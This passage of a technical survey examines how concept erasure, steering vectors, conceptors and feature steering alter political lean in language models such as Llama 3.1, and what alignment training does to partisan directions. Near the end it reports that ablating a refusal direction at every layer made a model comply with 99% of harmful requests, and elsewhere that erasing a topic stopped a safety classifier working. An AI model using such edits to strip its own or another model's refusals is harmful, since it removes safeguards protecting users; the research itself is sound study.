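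In the earlier example, ablation left a text with a component of 0 along v and 1.8 at right angles to it. Suppose the next layer adds half of the right-angle component along v whenever that component is positive. The text then has a component of 0.9 along v, while a text with −1.8 at right angles still has 0. If the parties' texts differ in the right-angle component, they can therefore differ along v again after one layer. Because this step is nonlinear, it can separate the parties even after LEACE has made their averages equal, as the feed-forward units described earlier can.

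If an edit changes only some tokens, attention heads can also bring back party information from the unedited ones. Even an edit to every token may remove a property only from their average. Suppose two tokens have values of +1 and −1 for that property. Their plain average is 0, but an attention head that gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produces 0.5.

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, measured such a recovery in a 12-layer transformer for galaxy data. They applied LEACE after the first layer to remove information about how spread out a galaxy looks. They scored linear probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts:

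| Where they probed | R², no edit | R², after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the first layer (edited) | 0.903 | 0 |
| After the second layer's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 |

The property was almost as easy to predict one step later as in the unedited model, but the information that came back did not fully replace what the edit had removed. At the end of the model, the score of a probe for redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance, fell from 0.918 to 0.865. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only 0.011. A language model might recover more or less than this, but it has the same basic structure of attention and a residual stream.

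Similar evidence comes from a language model that runs the same layers several times in a loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) deleted the direction for a concept in the prompt. When it did this only in the second loop, all 42 test answers survived because later loops computed the concept again. When it deleted ten directions in that loop, only 6 of the 42 survived. A model may therefore recover easily from losing one direction but not from losing a wider set.

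One could instead delete the same direction at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this at all 80 layers of a language model to suppress a response pattern it calls a derail. In two tests, derails fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5 out of 50. When a random direction was deleted, the counts were 19 and 23.

A direction found at one layer may be wrong at others. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studied 17 concepts in 29 models and found that a concept's direction changes across the layers where the model builds it up. The cosine similarity between the directions at the start and end of those layers averaged 0.285, so ablating the earlier direction would leave about 96% of the later one's length. Someone who wants to remove the concept of party at every layer therefore needs to find its direction separately at each one.

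### Later components that offset an edit

Later layers can also respond to the edit. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous one added. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which include Tam's layer 18. When they removed a layer's whole contribution, the next layer sometimes partly made up for the loss by adding a vector that pointed in a similar direction to the one removed.

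They also estimated how a layer responds to a small change along each direction. For the directions that mattered most in the previous layer's output, the responses clustered around −1 and 0.5. A response of −1 means the layer fully cancels the change. If ablation subtracts 2.6 along such a direction, the next layer adds 2.6 back. With a response of 0.5, the next layer subtracts a further 1.3, which strengthens the edit. It is not known which response applies to the party direction, and the estimate may not hold for large edits.

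Ahmad and colleagues propose that this kind of recovery, known as self-repair, comes from components that are always active, a simpler explanation than components that switch on when something is missing. They studied how four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Some later components always counteracted those neurons in proportion to the strength of their signal. When the researchers weakened the signal, these components counteracted it less.

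For example, suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score for "true" and a later component subtracts 3 in response, for a total of 7. Removing the neuron makes the score 0, because the later component then subtracts nothing. The score would be −3 if the component still subtracted 3, so the model can look as if it has repaired 3 points of damage, although the component has followed the same rule throughout.

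Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found a reliable response of this kind in 68, of which 52 opposed the original signal and 16 reinforced it. If the party direction works similarly, deleting it would also remove the responses that oppose it, so the text would change less than the size of the edit suggests.

Some components of a language model may have little effect until others are removed, so testing components one at a time in an intact model can miss these backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them by removing one set of components and measuring which of the rest become more important. It found backups in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and applied the method to eight other models from six families. Because of such backups, a search for everything that affects political answers would need to continue after the first removal.

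### Erasing a concept at every layer

The layer-by-layer procedure in *LEACE*, called concept scrubbing, deals with some of these problems:

1. Run labelled text up to the first layer and fit LEACE to the activations there.
2. Apply the edit and pass the edited activations through that layer.
3. Fit a new edit to the activations that come out, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later layers. If someone fitted every edit to the unedited model and then applied them together, the later edits would not match the activations they were applied to. Fitting them in sequence removes any linear trace that has reappeared at later layers.

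The paper tested the procedure by erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from seven language models. It fitted the edits on about 4 million tokens and tested the models on another 4 million. The table gives results for four of the models in bits per byte, where lower means the model predicts text better. SAL is an older linear eraser that does not adjust for correlations between the numbers in an activation. The last row is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

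| Bits per byte | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Parts of speech erased, LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.57 |
| Parts of speech erased, SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.17 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, the rise from 0.69 to 1.73 means the typical probability the model gives each byte of the correct text falls from about 62% to 30%. Erasing the same number of random directions made no difference, so the damage came from the particular directions LEACE removed. *LEACE* presents this as strong evidence that the models rely on linear information about parts of speech.

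The size of the damage is harder to interpret. SAL erases the same labels as LEACE but does far more harm, so much of its effect must come from removing other information. LEACE may have side effects too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted text less accurately than predictions based only on token frequencies. Losing grammatical information should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so the later layers were probably receiving activations unlike any from their training.

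Side effects were smaller in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which used concept scrubbing to remove syntax from models that translate sentences or convert them into formal representations. To check for other damage, the paper tested whether a linear classifier could still translate individual words, which requires no syntax. Accuracy fell only slightly. A similar check after removing party information would measure how well the model answers questions unrelated to politics.

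Scrubbing party should disrupt the model's predictions less than scrubbing parts of speech. With two parties, LEACE removes one direction per layer, compared with up to 17 for 18 parts of speech, and most next-word predictions probably depend less on party than on grammar. LEACE also doesn't depend on where zero lies, because it moves every text's score to the average in the data used to fit it. If that data contains the same number of tweets from each party, this average is the midpoint between the two parties' average scores.

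The procedure would address Tam's concern about linear information that reappears in later layers, but it would leave the other causes of lean largely in place. Nonlinear traces and conditional leakage could remain at every layer, and so could any lean that doesn't depend on the input. *LEACE* calls for tests on concepts much narrower than parts of speech, with checks on whether behaviour changes as expected, and political party would be a suitable concept to test.

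### Erasing lean or erasing politics

The result also depends on which texts the researcher compares. They can contrast left-leaning texts with right-leaning ones to remove political lean, or political texts with texts about other things to remove the topic of politics.

Suppose the first number in an activation records whether a text is political, and the second records its political lean. Half the texts are political, split evenly between left and right, and the rest are recipes.

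| | Left-leaning text | Right-leaning text | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Lean erased | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Topic erased | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) |

After the researcher erases political lean, the activation still shows that a text is political, but not which side it is on. If the researcher erases the topic instead, a linear probe can still separate left from right but can no longer separate politics from recipes. A model that has lost the topic could therefore still give partisan answers, and might also fail to recognise when a question calls for balance.

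Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, used LEACE to erase the topic. Erasing it changed how often models declined to answer politically sensitive prompts and stopped one safety classifier from working.

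## Steering a model toward the political centre

Steering shifts all of a model's activations in the same direction, so that a model whose answers lean left might end up in the middle. Unlike erasure, which aims to remove the information about political lean from the activations, it keeps that information. Researchers have tried steering on several open models, mostly measuring the result with political questionnaires.

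### What adding a vector does to the scores

Steering adds the same vector, αv, to every activation, so a probe at that layer ranks texts by political lean exactly as before. Steering also works poorly for a model that leans different ways on different subjects. Suppose a model scores −0.4 on taxes and +0.2 on policing, where negative means left and zero means neutral. The average is −0.1, so adding 0.1 to both scores brings the average to zero. But the scores are now −0.3 and +0.3, which is closer to the centre on taxes and further from it on policing.

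| Edit | Taxes | Policing | Average | Average distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Add 0.1 to both | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Halve both | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Subtract each score from itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row would look like a complete success if a test reported only the average. Halving does better on the last column, but it requires multiplication. *DSO* (2025) gives a general steering formula that allows multiplication, h + λ(a ⊙ h + b), where ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. If a is zero, the formula is ordinary steering with the vector b. If every entry of a is −1, b is zero and λ is 0.5, the edit halves the whole activation, including the political scores. A more selective edit would halve only the component along v.

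Some methods use an adaptive strength, varying α from text to text. This can bring both subjects closer to zero, but only if α depends on the text's own lean and can change sign. If α always equals minus the text's component along v, steering becomes ablation, as in the last row. If α varies for some other reason and always has the same sign, steering can still push the policing answers further right.

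This arithmetic is exact only at the edited layer. Later layers are nonlinear, so an equal push may change the model's answers on one subject but not on another.

### The Political Compass Test

Most of these studies use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* counts 14 statements about the economy and 18 about personal social values, with the rest on international affairs, wider society, religion and sex. One statement is that globalisation should serve humanity before it serves multinational companies. Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

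The answers produce an economic coordinate, from left to right, and a social coordinate, from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and 10. Researchers often use a reverse-engineered version of the scoring, in which 17 statements count towards the economic coordinate and the other 45 towards the social one.

The test has no neutral option, and its coordinates add up many answers, so a model can score near the centre by agreeing strongly and equally with left-wing and right-wing statements. Forced choices make models and languages easy to compare, but they only show which answer a model gives in that format, not what it would write in response to an ordinary question. The same paper cites Röttger and colleagues, who found that two older models gave more right-leaning libertarian answers to open questions than to multiple-choice ones.

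Results can also change when the questions become more concrete. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare themselves with candidates. The models agreed most with parties on the left. Barmettler then asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, using the government's own summaries. Five of the eight models compared agreed most often with the centrist party Die Mitte. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes (correlation −0.25), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

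Two of the eight voted "no" on 83% and 94% of the referenda, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Forced-choice answers can therefore reflect a general tendency to reject change, which is easy to mistake for a political lean. Someone who steers a model to the middle of a questionnaire may also find that it was already centrist on real decisions, or that the edit moved it away from the centre on those decisions.

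### Compass statements as steering data

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, used the test to build the steering vectors as well as to choose the prompts. They turned its statements into pairs that take opposite political positions, in English, Urdu and Punjabi, and kept only pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.15. They then ran the statements through two open 7-billion-parameter models, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek.

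At each of five layers, they trained a logistic regression to separate the two sides and scaled its weight vector to length 1. One method added each vector only at its own layer. The other, which they call an ensemble, averaged the five vectors, giving more weight to layers where the regression separated the sides well, and added the average at all five layers. Both methods used a strength of 1.

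For English prompts, the ensemble cut measured social bias by about 50% but economic bias by less than 5%. The single-layer vector cut economic bias by up to 30% but social bias by less than 5%. Part of the ensemble's advantage on social questions may come from making a larger total change. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so by the last of the five layers the activation has received five additions instead of one. The averaged vector may also fit none of the layers well, because a concept's direction can change considerably between layers.

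The researchers mainly measured bias by counting words. Their economic list includes left-leaning words such as "inequality" and "regulation" and right-leaning words such as "growth" and "innovation". The score is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum, so an answer that uses "inequality", "regulation" and "growth" once each scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, towards the left.

Counting keywords can misjudge political bias. The sentence "regulation strangles small firms" counts as left-leaning because it contains the word "regulation", even though it criticises regulation. An answer with none of the listed words scores zero, however partisan it is, so an edit that makes the text vaguer will seem to reduce bias. Keyword counts are easy to compute and repeat, and they can show that steering changed a model's vocabulary, but not that the answer treats both sides fairly. *Steering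 Towards Fairness* acknowledges that word lists may miss subtler bias and calls for human evaluation.

The paper also reports scores for Urdu that fall outside the keyword measure's range of −1 to 1. These probably come from a classifier the researchers used to rate agreement with each statement from −10 to 10.

| Model, in Urdu | Economic, before | Economic, after | Social, before | Social, after |
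|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.23 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.23 | 0.2 |

The two economic zeros are summary scores, so opposite leanings on different statements could have cancelled out. DeepSeek's social score crossed from one side of the centre to the other, which suggests that a steering strength of 1 was slightly too high for it. The researchers had chosen that strength by trial, and higher strengths reduced bias less. Such tuning is common, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc, with weak steering having too little effect and strong steering damaging the output.

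### From one language to many

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested seven models in 14 languages, using 11 wordings of the instruction that accompanied each statement. Larger models in the same family gave more libertarian-left answers, and this lean tended to be strongest in English. In Turkish, one of the smaller models, Aya-Expanse-8B, fell firmly in the authoritarian-right quarter. A steering strength tuned in English could therefore push the same model away from the centre in Turkish.

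The steering experiment covered one of the seven models, Llama-3.1-8B, in five of the languages. For each attention head, the researchers averaged the outputs for 1,280 liberal texts and for 1,280 conservative texts, and used the difference between the averages as that head's steering direction. They call this the centre-of-mass method. They then added the directions to the outputs of the 256 heads, a quarter of the total, that best separated the two groups of texts. In English, steering moved the model's position towards the chosen side for all 11 wordings. Directions from English text also worked in the other four languages.

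These pushes were very large. The method multiplies each head's direction by the standard deviation of the texts' scores along it, and then by a strength setting. The main test used a strength of 25, which means a push of 25 standard deviations, whereas few texts would naturally lie more than about three from the average. In some languages, the model often stopped giving usable answers. The table shows the average number of invalid answers out of 62 at a strength of 25.

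| Language | No steering | Steered to conservative | Steered to liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

If a scorer counts invalid answers as zero, a model can move toward the centre by failing to answer. More than half of the steered Turkish model's test answers were invalid and scored this way. The experiment also steered toward either side rather than toward the centre, so it shows that steering can shift a model's position, but not that it can keep the model at the centre on every subject.

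Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, aimed for the centre and tried to handle differences between languages by aligning the activations first. For each language, they looked for a rotation that brings its activations as close as possible to the English ones. If political lean ran along the first number of the activations in English and the second in Urdu, a quarter turn would line them up. A rotation changes where the political direction points without changing how far apart the texts are. They then averaged the difference between neutral and biased activations across languages to get one shared vector.

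The edit is stronger when the model is more certain about its next token. The formula measures uncertainty by entropy, scaled to be 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when all tokens are equally likely. If there are four possible tokens and two have a probability of 0.5 each, the uncertainty is 0.5 and the edit runs at half its maximum strength. This is meant to correct confident partisan answers most and barely change hesitant ones. But a model can also be almost certain of the next word in a plain factual sentence, and *Bias Beyond Borders* concedes that confidence may not reflect political certainty.

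As printed, the final formula subtracts the vector that points from biased to neutral, which would move activations away from neutral. The surrounding text describes moving them toward neutral, so this is presumably a sign error.

The paper reports average scores for 32 languages before and after steering, on a scale from −10 to 10 where negative means left or libertarian. Six of them are:

| Language | Before | After |
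|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Spanish | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Thai | 1.36 | 0.46 |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 |

With steering, the average distance from zero across all 32 languages fell from 0.92 to 0.31. Every language stayed on its original side of zero and kept between 31% and 44% of its original score. The number of languages with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero fell from 14 to seven.

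Steering cannot have pushed every language equally to the right, because Portuguese moved right while Zulu moved left. The widths of the English confidence intervals imply that scores on individual statements had a standard deviation of about 4.1 before steering and 2.2 after it. A constant shift would have left that spread unchanged, so the individual answers must have become milder. A vector that runs from opinionated text to neutral text could do this by turning strong agreement into mild agreement, whichever side the statement favours.

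This is a better result than a zero average alone, but with a standard deviation of 2.2, many single answers still leaned one way or the other. The score also combines the economic and social coordinates into one number, so a left-wing economic lean and an authoritarian social lean can cancel out. A classifier assigned the scores, and the models tested had about 7 billion parameters.

### Why a vector between two poles takes a side

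The choice of texts to compare matters here, as it does for erasure. In the earlier recipe example, left-leaning texts were at (1, −1), right-leaning texts at (1, 1) and recipes at (0, 0), where the second number is political lean.

Subtracting the left average from the right average gives (0, 2). Adding any positive multiple of this vector moves every text to the right, including those that already lean right. Subtracting the recipe average from the average of both political groups gives (1, 0). Adding this vector makes a text more political without favouring a side, and subtracting it makes the text less political. Neither vector moves left-leaning and right-leaning texts towards each other.

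Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, measured this one-sidedness for sentiment in the small open model Gemma-2-2B-IT. They recorded how often the steered output scored higher for the intended sentiment than the unsteered output. With the vector from negative to positive, this happened 64% of the time on prompts that called for positive text, but only 16% of the time on prompts that called for negative text.

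| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from negative to positive | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Vector from positive to negative | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |

A conceptor is a matrix that multiplies a model's activations, rather than a vector added to them. It keeps the directions a concept uses and weakens the rest. To build one for politics, the researchers pool activations from left-leaning and right-leaning texts. For each principal direction in the pool, they calculate σ, the average squared component of the activations along it. The conceptor then multiplies an activation's component along that direction by σ/(σ + 1/a²), where a is a setting called the aperture.

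With an aperture of 10, 1/a² is 0.01. A direction with σ = 1 keeps 99% of its component, one with σ = 0.01 keeps half, and one with σ = 0.0001 keeps 1%. The gentler version of the method takes a weighted average of the original activation and the conceptor's output, so even the weakest directions keep part of their component. Because the pool includes both sides, the conceptor can preserve several political directions instead of the one that a single vector represents.

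The conceptor steers a model towards politics as a subject, but it did not make the model neutral. The researchers gave Gemma 300 questions, each with a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and two neutral ones. Without steering, Gemma chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time and a neutral one about 8% of the time. With the conceptor, left-leaning choices rose to 84% and neutral choices fell to zero. If the neutral choices had simply been split between left and right in their original proportions, the left share would have been about 76%, so the edit also strengthened the existing lean.

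When the prompt said the model was a Republican, the unsteered model chose the left-leaning answer 50.3% of the time and the right-leaning one 44.0%. The conceptor raised these to 54.0% and 46.0%, again with no neutral answers. A method built to treat both poles alike can therefore still produce a lopsided result, because the model already leans to one side.

Conceptors can also suppress a concept, by keeping only what the original matrix would discard. Suppressing politics as a whole resembles erasing the topic and carries the same risk that the model avoids the subject instead of covering it fairly. The main advantage of conceptors over adding vectors was stability. The researchers counted a setting as broken when the steered outputs averaged more than twice the normal length, usually because of repetition. Adding the average activation for all the concept's texts broke 58% of settings,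 and subtracting the average for unrelated texts first reduced this to 30%. The gentler conceptor broke 13%, and a stronger version, which replaced the activation outright, broke 38%.

### Neutrality features and effects on other subjects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of whether a model has a direction for neutrality itself. The company steered Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized model at the time, with 29 of the 34 million features that a sparse autoencoder had learned. The 29 included features for left-wing ideologies, opposition to abortion, political neutrality, and presenting multiple perspectives.

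The model kept most of its accuracy on two tests of general and medical knowledge at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. Within it, features for impartiality and for multiple perspectives lowered social stereotyping scores in all nine categories of a standard test, including age and disability. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age score by 17%. The impartiality feature also slightly lowered the share of correct answers on the stereotyping test.

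Steering with the political-neutrality feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic read as a sign of neutrality. A model could reach 50% by opposing abortion on half the questions and supporting it on the rest, or by answering at random, and neither is the same as giving a balanced explanation. Steering with the same feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 24 percentage points.

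Other effects were harder to predict from a feature's description, because researchers had based the descriptions on the texts that activate each feature rather than on the effects of steering with it. Steering with the anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs raised them by only 3.9. A feature for awareness of gender bias increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%.

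Plain instructions have side effects similar to those of steering. In the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) told the model to adopt a view on abortion and then asked it about immigration. It gave anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to support abortion rights in general, and 51% of the time when told to oppose abortion in general. When told to hold mixed feelings about abortion, it gave anti-abortion answers 46.5% of the time, close to the result from the neutrality feature. A simple instruction is a sensible baseline for steering because it produced this result without access to the model's activations.

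An overall bias score can hide such effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared steering against social stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning. Steering mainly suppressed stereotyped outputs before fine-tuning, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs afterwards. A political test that counts only partisan answers could miss the same problem. Strong steering can also cause other damage, such as the invented quotations that appeared when Tam amplified the party direction.

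Steering for a purpose unrelated to politics can also change a model's political answers. Researchers first identified emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) describes them as internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what a model does, and looked for them in two open models. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues) then tested whether such vectors change answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voter-advice questionnaire. Users mark each policy statement "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", and the tool ranks the parties by how closely their official positions match (*Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, 2024).

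In Mistral-7B, positive emotions pushed individual answers to the left and negative emotions pushed them to the right, but the party ranking stayed the same under all 84 steered conditions. Checking only the ranking would have missed this shift, because a few answers can change without reordering the parties. For example, if a model agrees with one party on 25 statements and with the next on 19, two changed answers can only narrow the totals to 23 and 21.

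The other two models gave fixed answers to 89% and 95% of the statements, so the finding about emotions rests on one model. Hollbeck and colleagues also built a vector for the contrast between following moral rules and judging acts by their consequences. In Mistral-7B, this vector changed answers to moral dilemmas as expected but had no detectable effect on either political test.

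## What alignment training does to partisan structure

Unlike steering and erasure, alignment training changes a model's weights. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base model, which has not had this training, to see what the training did to the party direction.

Meta aligned Llama 3.1 over several rounds, using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Rejection sampling generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the best for further training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Tam notes that none of these methods is reinforcement learning, which many other developers use, so alignment may have changed their models differently.

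For each pair of answers, DPO lowers this loss:

−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability the model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is a constant chosen before training. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket equals log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss depends on the model only through the probabilities it gives to answers, so if a model can produce the preferred answers while keeping its partisan directions, DPO does not directly push it to lose them.

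### Balanced answers do not score zero

Tam ran 84 sentence openings through both models and scored the layer-18 activations along the party direction derived from congressional tweets. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

| | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 84 prompts | −0.500 | 1.253 | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| Instruct, 84 prompts | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.169 | 0.07 |
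| Democratic tweets | | | −0.086 | 0.073 |
| Republican tweets | | | 0.080 | 0.097 |

The range of scores shrank from 1.753 to about 0.4. The highest base score came from the prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes", which the base model continued in the foundation's own voice. The instruct model called the foundation a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The base model did not always take the same side. It wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster for the American people, and that Donald Trump's presidency was a disaster for the environment.

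The fall in range depends heavily on the Heritage prompt, whose score is almost five standard deviations above the base model's mean. The standard deviation is less sensitive to a single prompt, and it still fell by about 70%. But the base scores are hard to interpret, because Tam trained the probe only on Instruct's activations. Tam warns against reading the base scores as left or right, although the extreme ones did match the slant of the text.

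The narrowing may also have little to do with politics. Across the 84 prompts, the sparse autoencoder found 706 features active in the base model and only 244 in Instruct, so Instruct's activations seem to have become more alike in general. If so, their scores would narrow along many directions. Measuring the narrowing along random directions would show how much of it is specific to party, but the paper reports no such comparison.

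The mean matters more for editing the model. Instruct's answers average 0.169, which is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, yet Tam describes the text as neutral on all 84 prompts. The model's balanced answers therefore do not lie at zero on this axis. Setting the score to zero would move the average prompt left by 0.169, slightly more than the 0.166 that separates the average Democratic tweet from the average Republican one. There is no reason to expect this to make the text more balanced. It may not change the text at all, since 0.169 is small next to the steering strengths of 3 and 6 that Tam used.

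Moving every score to 0.169 would at least match the average of the balanced answers. But those answers' scores range from −0.011 to 0.388, a span more than twice the distance between the parties' averages, so a score within that range is weak evidence of whether an answer is balanced.

### What the average score consists of

With the sparse autoencoder, the score of an activation h along the party direction v splits into three parts:

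h·v = b·v + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·v) + error

where b is the autoencoder's constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is how strongly it is active. For Instruct, the averages over the 84 prompts are:

| Part of the score | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.013 | 8% |
| Total | 0.169 | 100% |

The constant is the same for every text in both models, so it can't explain why Instruct scores higher than the base model. Tam interprets it as the average position of the congressional tweets, but this doesn't fit the other figures, because that average must lie between the party means of −0.086 and 0.080. The constant is better understood as a learned starting score, which the features active on a typical tweet then lower.

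On a typical prompt, about 34 features push the score towards the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push it the other way by 0.191, leaving a net Republican push of 0.041. Feature 32143 has an average activation of 1.2 and a component of 0.027 along the party direction, so it contributes about 0.03. This is 79% of the net push but only about 14% of the total Republican push, because the opposing pushes largely cancel.

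The 20 tweets that activate this feature most share a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points and cited statistics, but their subjects range from Hamas to election reform. Republicans wrote 18 of them. Tam concludes that the feature tracks a formal style that alignment training encourages and that Republican members happened to use more often. The sample is small, but this interpretation is consistent with Instruct's tendency to answer in lists. If it is correct, part of the "Republican" score measures formatting, and removing that part would not improve political balance.

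### Five silent features

Tam also tracked five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration, crime and inflation, and Democratic advocacy on abortion and guns. In the base model, some were occasionally active. The anti-Biden feature was active on the Heritage prompt, and the abortion-and-guns feature on six prompts, including ones about healthy breakfasts and buying a car. In Instruct, all five features had an activation of exactly zero on all 84 prompts.

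An exact zero doesn't necessarily mean that a feature was inactive, because this type of autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, even one that ranked 65th. Alignment training did not delete the five features. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam identified them from Instruct's own activations on tweets, where they were active. The prompts may be part of the reason they were zero here, since a tweet usually makes a partisan point and an opening such as "Medicare for All would" hasn't made one yet. But the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the base model received the same ones.

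### Is the partisan direction disconnected from the answers?

Tam distinguishes functional neutrality, where a model's answers are balanced, from structural neutrality, where the model has no partisan directions. These correspond closely to output neutrality and representational neutrality. According to Tam, Instruct has only functional neutrality, which alignment training produced by "severing the causal pathway from partisan geometry to output generation".

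To test this, Tam steered both models on 12 prompts, using five single features and the whole party direction. In the clearest example, steering with the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while Instruct still described what the programmes are designed to do. On abortion, a feature for progressive advocacy led the base model to criticise the ban on federal funding, but that model had already called abortion access a right without steering. The same feature did affect Instruct's description of diversity programmes, which mentioned "systemic barriers". Tam calls this a subtle change of framing.

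The paper also reports that steering moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models, and takes this as a sign that the representations still respond. The generated texts are better evidence than these shifts, which are equal because of arithmetic. Adding α times a feature's direction d changes the score by α(d·v), where v is the party direction, in any model, regardless of how the addition affects its output. The reported shifts also don't match this formula. At a strength of 6, the whole party direction should move the score by 6, but the paper gives 12. The formatting feature should move it by 6 × 0.027, or about 0.16, but the paper gives 0.44.

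All the steered texts that Tam prints come from steering single features. But pushing Instruct along the whole direction, as Tam did in *The Amplifying Mirror*, often reversed its positions. *The Neutral Mask* acknowledges this result and calls the model's neutrality fragile, which is more accurate than calling the pathway "severed". Instruct appears to make little use of the direction under ordinary conditions and to resist pushes along single features, but a large enough push along the whole direction still changes what it writes.

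The two papers measure steering strength on different scales, so it is unclear whether the whole direction is more effective or Tam steered more strongly. Very strong steering might also work by moving activations outside their normal range, which would reveal little about how the model normally uses them. Both papers study a single 8-billion-parameter model.

### Directions that survive training and directions that change

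A more direct way to test whether alignment training preserves a direction is to find it in the base model and apply it to the aligned one. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, using the same pair of Llama models but two concepts other than party.

The first was truthfulness. They took the difference between a model's average activations for true and for false statements, and used this direction to classify new statements. On Instruct's activations, the base model's direction worked about as well as Instruct's own. The accuracies were 95.9% and 94.7% for statements about which country a city is in, and the two were within four percentage points of each other on all six sets of statements. Steering with either direction flipped Instruct's true-or-false answers about equally well.

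The second was refusal, for which Du and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones. They ablated the direction at every layer to stop Instruct from refusing harmful requests, and added it at one layer to make Instruct refuse harmless ones. They took a third version of the direction from an intermediate model that had only supervised fine-tuning.

| Source of the direction used on Instruct | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
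|---|---|---|
| No edit | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on Instruct, so whether a direction carries over depends on the concept. The party direction may well carry over, as the truthfulness direction does, because a model learns what Republicans and Democrats write mainly from its original training text. The habit of answering a political question with both sides' arguments could be more like refusal, which alignment training teaches and which has its own direction. If so, strengthening or weakening the habit would require finding and editing its own direction rather than the party direction.

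### The earlier case of toxicity

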